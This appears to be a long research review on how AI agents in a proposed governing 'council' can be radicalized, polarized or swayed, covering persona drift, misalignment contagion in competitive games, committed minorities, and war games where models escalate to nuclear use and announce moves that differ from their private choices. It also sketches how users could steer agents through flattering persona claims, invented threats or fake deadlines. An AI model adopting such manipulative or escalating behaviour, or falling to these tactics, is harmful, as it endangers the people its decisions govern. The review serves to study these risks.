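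The answers about war, which are the most relevant to a council, changed when the question was worded differently, probably because the alternative wording triggered the model's safety training. In some replies, the target said that it was an AI with no feelings, time or money to give. Almost none of the early replies said this, but 6% to 8% did by the end of the reinforcement conversations, perhaps because the beliefs had become extreme enough to trigger the safety training. Excluding these replies did not change the overall pattern.

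A persona's agreement to go to war on a questionnaire also has no consequences, although choosing between fixed options is closer to voting than to giving a speech. Observations of agents that do act are harder to interpret. Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026), in *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, studied Chirper.ai, a social platform whose users are all AI agents. Agents exposed to more toxic posts were more likely to post toxic content themselves. But exposure was not assigned at random, so agents that were already prone to toxicity may have encountered more of it.

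Seckin and colleagues did not test whether the extreme beliefs lasted. They suggest that a later study could challenge the radicalized target with counterarguments. Testing whether the target's disposition had changed would also require clearing its context. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing persistence in *Mind Viruses*, which studies planted goals that agents could save in memory files and pass on. Harmful goals, including the dominance of one country, spread less readily than harmless ones, and a brief warning in the standing instructions stopped nearly all of the spread.

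### The German voter study

An earlier experiment gave the persona to the user instead of the model. In *German Voter Personas Can Radicalize LLM Chatbots via the Echo Chamber Effect* (2024), Bleick, Feldhus and colleagues took 96 statements from an online tool that helps Germans decide how to vote and asked open models to rate each one from 1 (fully disagree) to 5 (fully agree). Then they asked again with one of 54 self-descriptions in front of the statement, as if a supporter or politician of one of six parties were asking. Six of the nine models gave usable ratings.

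In most of the six, about one in ten answers switched to the position of the user's party. Supporters of the right-wing populist AfD caused the most switches, at 23.6% on average, and supporters of the centre-left SPD caused the fewest, at 11.4%.

The models' default answers leaned slightly left, and an answer that already matches a party cannot switch to it, so the gap does not mean that extreme users are twice as persuasive. If a model agreed with the SPD on 70 of the 96 statements before it knew anything about the user, only 26 answers could move toward the SPD. If it agreed with the AfD on 30, then 66 could move toward the AfD.

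"Radicalize" is also a strong word for the result, because each test was a single question with no conversation, and moving to a party's position on a policy is different from wanting to fight for it. *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar test on six commercial models, using descriptions of leading German parliamentarians. The models' answers moved again, but Batzner and colleagues thought personalization described this better than sycophancy.

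The German results suggest that an e-resident might influence a council agent just by describing who they are, without a campaign. The agent could treat a proposal from "a retired coastguard officer who has watched these boats for twenty years" more favourably than an anonymous one.

### When another player is hostile

Hostile pressure can also come from an agent in the same conversation. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model play games in which cooperation is best for the group but betrayal can earn a player more points. In their prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who betray each other get 1 each. If only one betrays, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In each of five rounds, the players wrote one short message and then decided separately how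 to treat each opponent. One version of the rules also included a warning that the player with the lowest score would be shut down.

In some games, all three players had default instructions, which said only that they were competitive game players and should follow the rules. In the mixed games, one player had the default instructions, another was told to value honesty and other players' well-being, and a third was told to win by any means, including lies. Before and after each game, the researchers gave the default player yes-or-no questionnaires on 12 traits. Its score for each trait was the share of its answers that matched the trait.

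Four of the traits were antisocial: Machiavellianism, psychopathy, believing that the end justifies the means, and willingness to manipulate people. The table gives the average change in these four scores, in percentage points. The last two columns cover mixed games in which the researchers tried a countermeasure at every turn.

| Model | All default | Mixed | Mixed, instructions repeated | Mixed, instructions and traits repeated |
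|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +23 | +34 | −3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +11 | +35 | +42 | +10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +2 | +3 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −8 | −7 | +9 | −16 |

Chang and colleagues call the spread of such traits between models misalignment contagion. Contagion from a hostile player cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek and Llama became more antisocial even when no player had instructions to be malicious (first column). Competition alone was apparently enough to cause this. The mixed games added about 25 points for Llama and 9 for DeepSeek, but almost nothing for the other two models. Qwen's antisocial scores fell in both kinds of game. An operator choosing a model for a council would therefore need to test how that model reacts to hostile agents.

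The changes also occurred in short conversations, which averaged only about 1,200 to 1,850 tokens, or roughly 900 to 1,400 English words, by the last turn. A debate among 17 agents who each make a statement and a reply would probably be several times longer.

Like the radicalization experiment, this one used questionnaires given while the game was still in the model's context. The default player gave different answers after meeting a malicious player, but the experiment doesn't show that it would still answer differently in a new session.

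### Repeating instructions and restating character

Repeating the default instructions at every turn made matters worse in all four models. This seems to conflict with the earlier experiments, in which reminders reduced drift. Chang and colleagues explain that training gives a model cooperative tendencies that are not in the instructions. Repeating the instructions strengthens only what is in them, and here they described the model as "a competitive game player". But the reminders in the earlier experiments included the behaviour that the experimenters wanted to preserve.

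If a council repeated "You are Genghis Khan, conqueror of nations" to an agent before every vote, that agent might therefore become more aggressive. But repeating "You are Mahatma Gandhi, ethics adviser" might do little to make an agent more non-violent unless the instructions mention non-violence.

The alternative that Chang and colleagues propose, steering with implicit traits, puts the unwritten tendencies into words:

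1. Before the game, the model answers the trait questionnaires.
2. Any trait on which it scores above 85% counts as part of its character.
3. During the game, the software repeats the instructions and adds that the player adheres to a statement expressing one of those traits, such as "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect."

This reminder needs only text, so a company that rents its model could use it, unlike activation capping. It did better than repeating the instructions alone in 33 of 40 comparisons across the antisocial traits and six prosocial ones, such as agreeableness. It was less effective when the software added it at only about half of the turns, and the average antisocial score still rose by 10 points for DeepSeek and 21 for Llama.

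Part of the improvement may come from how Chang and colleagues measured it. The reminders came from the same collection of statements as the questionnaires, so a model could score better by agreeing with text it had just read. That can't fully explain the lower antisocial scores, because the reminders did not include statements about those traits. However, a model that has just read about kindness may be less likely to endorse manipulation.

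The games provide some evidence about results outside the questionnaires. In three of the four models, the default player won more often with trait reminders than with repeated instructions alone. In the fourth, gpt-oss-120b, its win rate fell from 41% to 20%. A more cooperative agent can be easier to exploit, so a council would need to consider that risk before giving its defence minister such reminders.

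### Conqueror and pacifist personas

None of these experiments used historical leaders, so we can only infer how their results apply to a council. A Genghis Khan or Caesar persona probably starts with views that hostile messages can reinforce, such as admiration for conquest. A user would only need to agree with the persona, praise it and criticise its opponents, much as the influencers did. A Gandhi persona has fewer such views, so a user would have to start from a belief it does hold, such as opposition to foreign domination, and describe the neighbouring islanders as colonisers. Reinforcement did spread to related beliefs in the experiment, but the targets had named those beliefs themselves, and going from opposing colonialism to supporting an invasion is a much bigger change.

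This inference assumes that a model plays a conqueror convincingly, but it often may not. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) asked models to play characters at four moral levels, from paragons to villains, and found that the less moral the character was, the less faithfully the models played it. They had particular trouble with deceitful and manipulative characters, and often replaced subtle malice with superficial aggression. An agent that played a conqueror this way could still vote for an invasion, though it would be a poor strategist.

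Harsh personas can also soften over time. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), three models playing sarcastic characters became less adversarial over long conversations, and cold characters became warmer. The research group NERDS (2026) similarly describes simulated echo chambers in which agents that began with the same view on a divisive topic moved away from it, often toward liberal positions. A user who keeps pushing a conqueror persona toward aggression might therefore have to counter its drift toward the model's usual manner.

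The designer of a pacifist persona can make its convictions explicit. Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, gave agents a written list of beliefs, each with a strength from 1 to 5, and told them how open-minded to be. The agents had to revise their beliefs according to a simple rule:

$$v' = v + \lambda a,$$

where $v$ is the strength of a belief, $a$ is the force of an argument for or against it, and $\lambda$ is the agent's openness, from 0 to 1. If a Gandhi agent holds "conquest is never justified" at strength 5, an argument with a force of −2 lowers it to 4 when $\lambda$ is 0.5, but only to 4.8 when $\lambda$ is 0.1. Openness has much the same role here as $s$ in Friedkin and Johnsen's model.

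The rule was part of the task that Bilgin and colleagues gave the agents, so it is not a discovery about models. They did find that agents instructed to be more open-minded changed their beliefs more often, and that the stated strength of a belief affected how well an agent resisted opposing views. GPT-4o-mini was very reluctant to change at the two lowest levels of openness. The same settings would entrench a conqueror's beliefs just as well. However, agents with written beliefs still tended to change their views when several others disagreed with them, to an extent that depended on the size of the group.

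## Groups of agents: does discussion polarize them, and can a few sway the rest?

An AI council might become more aggressive without users steering it if its members leaned slightly toward force and discussion pushed them further that way, as it does in many human groups. But in most experiments with groups of language models, agents that start with different opinions have tended to move toward one another. How far they move depends heavily on the model.

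Computer scientists often use "polarization" to mean a split into two opposing camps rather than a shift of the whole group. A council could become unanimously aggressive without splitting, so researchers who test only for splits would miss the shift.

### Agents that compromise

In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) re-created Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiment with four agents. The agents began with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, an average of 1.5. They discussed a question until they agreed, and then each gave a new rating. Because the group already leaned positive, group polarization would have raised the average.

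The researchers ran this discussion 24 times, eight times on each of three models, with varied wording. The average shift was −0.09 points, which is indistinguishable from zero given the standard deviation of 0.56 across runs. The agents mostly compromised, with the group's final average between 1 and 2 in 21 of the 24 runs.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether adding a sentence to every agent's profile could produce polarization. One sentence said that the agent would rather say what it thinks than take a middle position. It made the agents talk two and a half times as much, but their ratings didn't change. A sentence saying that the agent cared about the question didn't produce polarization either, although human groups polarize most readily on subjects that matter to them. The only sentence that reliably changed the ratings said that the agent would rather not hold the group up, and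 it lowered the final average by 0.23 points.

The theory of persuasive arguments offers a possible explanation. It holds that discussion polarizes a group only if members know different arguments beforehand, and the four agents in each run probably knew much the same arguments because they used the same model. If that is the reason, a council could be more prone to polarization if its agents run on different models, read different documents, or receive a stream of new arguments from users. The experiment did not test these cases.

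Tests of whether discussion splits agents into opposing camps have given similar results. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) placed agents in two communities, one with low and one with high opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. In all five models tested, discussion reduced the gap between the communities to about 38–55% of its original size. When the instructions gave agents a confirmation bias, the gap stayed at 102–109%. Yang concludes that such agents polarize only when something induces them to. Even the confirmation bias mostly preserved the gap the experimenter had created rather than widening it. In every model, an agent with strong opinions that faced a hostile neighbour either moved toward the neighbour's position or stayed put.

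In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had ten agents discuss subsidies for electric cars. In each of 20 rounds, every agent read the others' previous statements, wrote a new one and answered six questions that placed it on a scale from −1 (firmly against subsidies) to +1 (firmly in favour). The agents' opinions began with a standard deviation of 0.47. This spread shrank for all six models, to 0.08 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only to 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 5. When all the agents began neutral, their opinions stayed close together for 30 rounds.

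Only one arrangement clearly drove a mixed group further apart. The researchers labelled agents as members of opposing groups, told them what each group thought and gave more weight to each agent's own side. The spread within GPT-4.1's group rose from 0.47 to 0.58, while the other five models' groups held steady or converged. An operator who introduces council members as "hawks" and "doves" might create a similar division with some models.

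The form of the decision may matter too. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, agents that allocated funds tended toward consensus but kept more diverse views when they formed opinions freely than when they chose among options. A vote for or against a proposal is a choice among options, so asking each member for its own recommendation before the vote might preserve more disagreement.

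### Why some simulated societies split

Two earlier studies did find extreme camps, and both let opinions affect which agents talked to each other. *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) simulated thousands of agents discussing American party politics, gun control and abortion. Each agent decided whether to contact an acquaintance or a stranger and wrote a message to persuade them. The share of neutral agents fell from 40% to 22.5% on party politics, 5.1% on abortion and 0.4% on gun control.

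The agents increasingly sought out others on their own side, until such contacts made up 48.5–88.3% of all interactions. Contact with a more radical agent on the same side tended to make an agent more extreme, and contact with opponents sometimes did too. The effect of opponents conflicts with Yang's finding that agents do not move away from a hostile neighbour. The two studies used different models and different kinds of message, and either difference could explain the conflict.

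Piao and colleagues also noticed that agents often contradicted their assigned opinions. For example, one supposedly neutral agent wrote that it strongly supported the Democratic Party. Right-leaning agents contradicted theirs more often, and the left-leaning camp grew larger. When the researchers had agents check their messages for consistency, the two camps became about equal in size, but the society still split. The agents' political bias therefore explained the imbalance between the camps, but not the split.

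In Ohagi (2024), in *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers*, the experimenter controlled the contacts. A hundred agents debated whether AI should have human rights, and each heard five others per round. They held one of five positions, from −2 (AI absolutely must have rights) to +2 (it absolutely must not). For an agent with a positive position $s_i$, the weight given to meeting an agent at $s_j$ was

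$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(s_j-s_i)}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the simulation favours more extreme agents on the same side. Take an agent at +1. With $\alpha=0.5$, an agent at +2 has about 3.4 times the weight of one at −2. With $\alpha=1$, it has more than 15 times the weight. The table shows how GPT-4 agents ended up after ten rounds.

| Starting group | Preference for like-minded extremes | Result |
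|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread opinions | Mild ($\alpha=0.5$) | 99 of 100 absolutely against |
| Evenly spread opinions | Strong ($\alpha=1$) | 55 absolutely against, 45 absolutely in favour |
| 60% mildly in favour | Mild | All absolutely in favour |
| 60% mildly in favour | Strong | Nearly 80% absolutely in favour, the rest absolutely against |
| Only ten agents | Either | A single shared position |

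A small council whose members all read one another's statements most resembles the ten-agent group. With five partners each, its agents could not avoid other opinions, and they always united. On that evidence, a council of 17 is unlikely to split into camps unless its members can ignore one another.

The third row is more worrying because it shows group polarization in the original sense. The average position started at −0.5, a mild lean in favour of AI rights, and ended at −2. When opinions started evenly spread, the same model ended at the opposite extreme, so starting with a majority reversed the outcome. However, the simulation favoured contact with extreme agents, and the more extreme positions came with more emotional reasons, either of which could have helped extreme views win. The result also comes from one question and a 2023 version of GPT-4. Liu and colleagues found compromise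 when their simulation didn't favour any contacts.

Letting newer models choose whom to hear can preserve disagreement, but it doesn't necessarily increase it. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues let agents name the peers they took seriously, then showed them only those peers' statements. GPT-4.1 agents mostly chose peers who agreed with them. The spread of their opinions fell from 0.47 to 0.44, compared with 0.34 when they heard everyone. GPT-5.6 Sol agents showed no such preference and converged whether they chose their peers or heard everyone.

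In Thomson's procedure, every agent reads every statement, which should discourage a split. Private chats could weaken this protection if the agents remember them. Residents who admire conquest might talk mainly to the Genghis Khan agent, and pacifists to the Gandhi agent. Each agent would then hear mostly one side, even though both attended the same debates.

### Convictions that last only in isolation

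The agents in most of these experiments had mild or randomly assigned opinions, while a council's historical figures should have firm ones. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues tested firm opinions by giving five agents personas strongly in favour of the subsidies, such as a climate scientist who considered them a moral necessity, and five agents personas strongly opposed, such as the head of a taxpayers' union. In a control condition, the same agents answered the questionnaire 20 times without writing or reading any statements, and all of them stayed on their assigned side. The table shows what happened when the agents talked.

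| Model | Spread without discussion | Spread after discussion | Still on assigned side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.67 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.39 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 60% |

A designer who interviewed each persona separately would have judged all five models reliable, but in discussion 40% of the Claude Opus 5 agents left their assigned side. Half of those crossed to the opposite side, and the rest presumably ended exactly in the middle. GPT-4.1's agents stayed on their assigned sides, and its supporters of subsidies became more extreme, with their average rising from +0.67 to +0.91.

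Both kinds of model carry risks for a council. If the members give up their convictions easily, the Genghis Khan agent may become more moderate, but so may the Gandhi agent, whose refusal to compromise was supposed to protect the council. If the members hold firm, both the pacifists and any conquerors that users have nominated will keep their views. The experiment used equal numbers on each side, so it does not show whether three firm agents could sway fourteen others.

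It does give some support to the Friedkin–Johnsen formula, in which members mix the group's average with their own starting view. In the groups with milder personas, the formula described discussions among GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 agents better than the alternatives did, though the evidence for GPT-4.1 was only moderate. Gemini 3.7 Flash fitted a different rule, in which all agents drift toward a common point. The worked example with three hardliners may therefore be a reasonable guide for some models but a poor one for others.

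### How many committed agents it takes

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested small minorities directly in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, using a naming game much like the one Centola and colleagues gave to people. It works as follows:

1. The software picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of two letters, Q or M.
2. Both gain 100 points if they chose the same letter and lose 50 if they did not.
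3. Each agent sees a record of its last few encounters before it chooses again. Nothing tells it that it belongs to a larger group.
4. Once the whole group uses one letter, the researchers add committed agents that always choose the other.

Agents with no history chose Q and M about equally often, but groups favored M. In 40 runs without committed agents, groups of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents settled on M every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups did so 26 times. In the study's terms, M is the strong convention and Q the weak one. The next table, from the study's supplement, gives the number of committed agents needed to overturn each.

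| Model | Group size | To overturn the strong convention | To overturn the weak convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The human threshold of about 25% falls inside this range, but the range is too wide to give a rule for councils. One Llama 3 agent could convert 47 others to the strong letter. In Llama 2 groups, the committed agents had to outnumber everyone else before the group abandoned the strong letter. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weak letter with no committed agents. The Llama 3 figures are less certain because they come from three runs instead of ten and from agents with a shorter memory.

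These differences suggest that it is more useful to ask what a minority promotes than how large it must be. A minority may need one member or none to promote something the model already tends toward, but many to oppose such a tendency. In a council, peace could be the strong convention, since developers train models to refuse violent requests. But a softer proposal, such as protecting fish stocks, could easily have the advantage instead. Testing single agents might not reveal which has the advantage, because single agents showed no preference between Q and M.

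The game also made changing sides unusually easy. In the Llama 3.1 data, agents almost always repeated their first choice if it had matched their partner's, and switched letters 97% of the time if it hadn't. A council member has no comparable reason to switch, since it loses no points by voting alone. It would also have persona instructions to follow, whereas the game gave agents no reason to prefer Q.

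### Group size and tests on single agents

A group can even reverse its members' preferences. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of socially loaded words in the naming game instead of letters. It measured how likely each of four models was to choose either word after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups of many sizes. A single Llama 3.1 agent leaned toward "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". In other cases, discussion strengthened a preference or created one where individuals had none.

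Group size affected how predictable the result was. When GPT-4o agents had to agree on "White" or "African", groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, compared with 72% for groups of ten, 98% for groups of 100 and nearly 100% for groups of 1,000. A few chance early choices can decide the outcome in a small group, but they tend to cancel out in a large one. For some models and word pairs, even two agents always reached the same result, while for others it took about 10,000 agents.

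A council of 17 may well be small enough for chance to affect its decisions. If it approved the fishing patrols, an operator could rerun the debate from the same starting point to see whether it approved them again. Passing in four runs out of ten would be much weaker evidence of the council's view than passing in all ten. Flint and colleagues did not test committed minorities, so it is unknown whether a larger council would resist one better.

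Yang found another reason not to rely on tests of single agents. In one test, Yang changed a neighbour's stated opinion and measured how far the agent's own opinion followed. DeepSeek V4 Pro moved 4.3 points for every 10 points its neighbour moved, and Claude Opus 4.8 moved 1.5. Yang calls this ratio the coupling gain, so DeepSeek's was 0.43 and Claude's was 0.15.

Claude looks much safer in a council on these scores, but its score rose from 0.15 to 0.42 when it faced five neighbours who agreed, and GPT-5.5's rose from 0.18 to 0.67. The order reversed in discussions among six agents who wrote arguments instead of numbers. Claude and GPT-5.5 groups converged almost completely, with final spreads of 3.0 and 4.6 on the 100-point scale, while DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups kept their differences, with spreads of 59 to 76.

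The reversal may not hold for models in general. Across 15 models, those that followed a single neighbour more closely tended to follow a group less, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance. A more direct measure, the pull of a group's written arguments on an agent, better predicted how far a whole group would converge. Across 16 models, its correlation with the group's final spread was −0.70. An operator should therefore test candidate models in written group discussion, because benchmarks in which a model argues with one persistent user could rank them in the wrong order.

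### Majorities and stronger models

Council members will rarely begin a debate evenly matched. In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran about 2,600 debates on subjects such as basic income and the death penalty. A neutral GPT-4o agent read both sides' arguments and, after each of three rounds, supported the debater it found most persuasive. The researchers varied how many debaters each side had and how capable their models were. They also swapped the sides, so that GPT-4o's own opinions would affect both equally.

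When two debaters argued against one and all three used the same model, the pair won about 62–65% of the rounds. Choi and colleagues interpret this as conformity to the majority. But a judge who picked one of the three debaters at random would choose a member of the pair 67% of the time, so the pair may have won more often only because it had two of the three debaters.

The effect of a stronger model is harder to dismiss. In debates between one agent on each side, the more capable model won about 67% of the rounds, compared with 50% by chance. A single stronger debater beat two weaker ones in about 62% of rounds, compared with 33% by chance. However, the models were small or old by current standards, such as GPT-4o-mini against GPT-3.5-turbo, and the judge only had to say who argued best, not change a conviction of its own.

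This suggests that a capable minority on a council may have more influence than its share of seats implies. If an operator saves money by giving only some personas a better model, those personas could dominate the debate. So could a resident who drafts proposals with a stronger model than the council uses. Running every seat on equally capable models would remove the personas' advantage but not the resident's.

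Some agents on the smaller or weaker side of a debate ended it by declaring complete agreement with their opponents, as the instructions allowed. In debates with eight agents against one, some of the majority's arguments grew more extreme. In one of these debates, the majority moved from balancing elite and public education to abolishing elite education. This resembles human group polarization, but Choi and colleagues give it as an example and do not measure how common such shifts were.

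### Why an agent's position changes

An agent that changes its opinion during a debate may not have been persuaded by the others. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues could check this because agents in their control condition answered the same questions repeatedly without discussion. Among agents with milder personas, Claude Opus 5's spread of opinions fell from 0.47 to 0.14 in the control condition and to 0.16 with discussion. The agents converged about as much on their own, so their convergence during discussion isn't evidence that they persuaded one another. GPT-4.1's spread rose to 0.60 without discussion and fell to 0.34 with it, so here discussion held back a movement toward the extremes.

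Investigators comparing a steered council with an identical one that never met the campaigners would therefore have to question both equally often. Otherwise, they might blame the campaigners for a change caused by repeated questioning, or miss the campaigners' influence because the model was drifting the other way.

Other agents' statements can change an agent's opinion without social pressure. Yang replaced the neighbour's opinion with a number attributed to no one. DeepSeek's coupling gain was 0.50 with the impersonal number and 0.47 with the neighbour's opinion, and Claude's was 0.09 and 0.11. Both models seemed to treat an opinion as evidence, much like any other number in the context. Hiding who wrote a proposal might therefore do little to reduce its influence.

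Agents may also be quicker to accept arguments than to reject them. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Cau and colleagues in which agents converged over several rounds of debate because of such an imbalance rather than sycophancy. Fallacious arguments contributed to the changes. If this holds for other models, training an agent not to flatter users would not necessarily stop it from accepting another agent's bad argument.

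A group can also return to what its model already believes. Yang separates this from ordinary averaging by starting the same group at different average opinions and comparing where it ends. If $m_0$ is the starting average and $p$ is the model's own belief, the final average is

$$m^* = (1-\kappa)m_0+\kappa p,$$

where $\kappa$ measures the pull of that belief. Suppose a council's members start with an average confidence of 60 out of 100 that the fishing boats carry weapons, while the underlying model would say 20 if asked alone. At $\kappa=0$, the group stays at 60, because its members only average their opinions. At $\kappa=0.75$, it falls to 30, and at $\kappa=1$ it ends at 20 wherever it began.

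On debatable subjects such as remote work and nuclear power, groups of all four models tested mostly ended near their starting average. But when they discussed whether the Earth is flat, Claude and GPT-5.5 groups ended about 46 points below their starting average, while Gemini groups moved by only 0.2 points. If enough members of a council running on that Gemini model began with a false belief, the model's knowledge would apparently not correct it. This matters because users may find it easier to change an agent's factual beliefs than its values.

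These changes may not last. In *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026), groups of agents repeatedly assessed gender stereotypes about occupations, and their influence on one another seemed to come entirely from the current context. For agents without memory, clearing the context should therefore remove the influence. Classical opinion formulas, by contrast, assume that each person carries an opinion from one round to the next.

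Planted agents and arguments retained from earlier rounds can both shift a group, even when the other members have had no contact with the person responsible. An operator therefore needs to control which agents join the group and what the software carries over between rounds. The wording of the personas can also help. In Ohagi's simulation, telling every agent that it was stubborn and always thought it was right left the group's opinions almost unchanged after ten rounds.

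### From letters and ratings to war

These experiments dealt with letters, car subsidies, flat-Earth claims and domestic politics, and no group had to decide whether to threaten a neighbour. An agent lost 50 points for a wrong letter, and rating car subsidies had no consequences, whereas a vote for war conflicts with training that developers repeat for every model. That training could make a council far more resistant than the naming game suggests.

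The groups were also more uniform than a council might be. All the agents in a group usually ran on the same model, and few had a persona longer than a sentence. They typically talked for 10 to 30 rounds, compared with one statement and one reply in Thomson's procedure. A single council debate may be too short to produce the convergence found in these studies, but if agents' positions are saved between debates, many short debates could have the effect of a long one.

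Yang's distinction between debatable and settled claims suggests an experiment that would test the question more directly. A researcher could start several otherwise identical councils at different levels of support for a border patrol, a blockade and an invasion, and let them talk. If every council returned to opposing the invasion, that question would be settled for the model, like the shape of the Earth, and a few aggressive members would probably achieve little. If the councils averaged their starting opinions on the patrol, whoever set those opinions would largely decide the vote.

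## War games: when do models choose aggression?

In a war game, unlike in the group experiments, agents can attack others. Each player leads a country through a simulated crisis and chooses moves from a list that usually runs from talks or concessions to armed force. None of the games below includes users who press for aggression, so the results show how often models choose it without steering.

### A nuclear crisis between two models

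In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games. The fictional states resembled the Cold War superpowers around 1960, with more warheads on one side and a larger army on the other. Every turn had four steps:

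1. Each model assesses the situation, its opponent and its own judgement.
2. It predicts the opponent's next move.
3. It announces a move and privately chooses one, which may be different.
4. The software reveals both choices at once and shifts territory toward the side that chose the more forceful move. A side that gets far enough ahead wins outright.

The models could choose among 30 moves, which they saw only as verbal descriptions. For his analysis, Payne numbered the moves from −95 (complete surrender) through 0 (returning to pre-crisis positions) to 1,000 (a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities). The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each of four levels.

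| Model | Nuclear signalling (125) | Tactical nuclear use (450) | Threat against cities (850) | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above an actual battlefield strike, so the second column may include a few games in which a model made a threat but never carried out a strike.

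Both sides signalled a readiness to use nuclear weapons in 95% of games, the figure in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). Payne's paper also reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, but Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75%. The lower figure may come from counting each player separately, since the three models' rates in the table average 76%.

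Full strategic war happened three times, and Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower nuclear move and the software raised it to full strategic war. Payne had built in such accidents, which affected 5–15% of nuclear-level moves.

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, which sit below zero on the escalation ladder, and only 6.9% of choices were a return to pre-crisis positions. The other 93% applied some pressure, even if it was only a diplomatic protest. This pattern matters more for a council than the nuclear strikes do, because the fishing patrols would sit low on the same ladder. The game's rules partly explain it. A player that held back while its opponent pushed forward lost territory, so conceding could make it harder to win.

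Threats rarely made the other side back down. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves. If council agents respond to threats in the same way, users could exploit this by reporting real or invented threats from the neighbouring island.

### Do deadlines make models more aggressive?

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by the deadline, whoever held more territory won. GPT-5.2's behavior differed the most between the two kinds of game. It reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. It lost every open-ended game against another model but won 75% of those with a deadline. Claude's typical peak level of escalation was about the same in both kinds of game.

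Payne suspects that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 very reluctant to escalate without ruling it out, and that the model escalated because it faced certain defeat. He cannot check this from outside OpenAI.

The games with deadlines also had more alarming stories than the open-ended games, which concerned nervous allies and rising powers. In one deadline scenario, both leaders learned that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another, that defeat could mean their execution. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories. He mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario in which nobody enforced the deadline and GPT-5.2 de-escalated, but he doesn't say how many there were.

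*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a simpler game to isolate the effect of the deadline. Copies of a model chose between attacking and doing nothing for up to ten rounds, and any attack ended the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for a player were attacking alone, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Four models played each version 20 times.

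| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, length unknown | 65% |
| Three players, length unknown | 81.3% |
| Two players, who know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players, length unknown, messages allowed | 42.5% |

The only difference between the first and third versions is that players in the third knew when the game would end. Game theory predicts the result, because in round ten, the last round, there is no future peace to protect, so attacking is better whatever the other player does. Both players can foresee this in round nine, so they have no reason for restraint then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The models often used this reasoning in their private explanations.

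Allowing messages reduced war, which Chupilkin attributes to signalling and reciprocity. The timing suggests, however, that most of the reduction came from knowing that messages were possible, rather than from anything the players wrote. Nearly all the wars in the first and last versions began in round one, before either player could have read a message.

A user can easily add a deadline to a proposal, for example by claiming that the island will lose its fishing rights on Friday. Neither study shows whether this would work on agents that vote on a policy instead of playing to win.

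### Why the rates differ so much between tests

Models look far more restrained when they answer one question at a time. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues wrote 76 crisis scenarios and asked eight models to recommend one of five responses: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat, or nuclear force. The models chose a nuclear option in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their answers, almost always the threat. Every model recommended nuclear force in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

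GPT-5.2 took part in both this benchmark and Payne's tournament. Some of the gap between its results is arithmetic, because a long game offers many chances to cross a line once. If a model used nuclear weapons on 2% of turns, independently each time, the chance that it would do so at least once in an 11-turn game would be

$$1-0.98^{11}\approx 0.20.$$

Payne's deadline games lasted about 11 turns on average. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in all eight that it played, so the setting must explain most of the difference.

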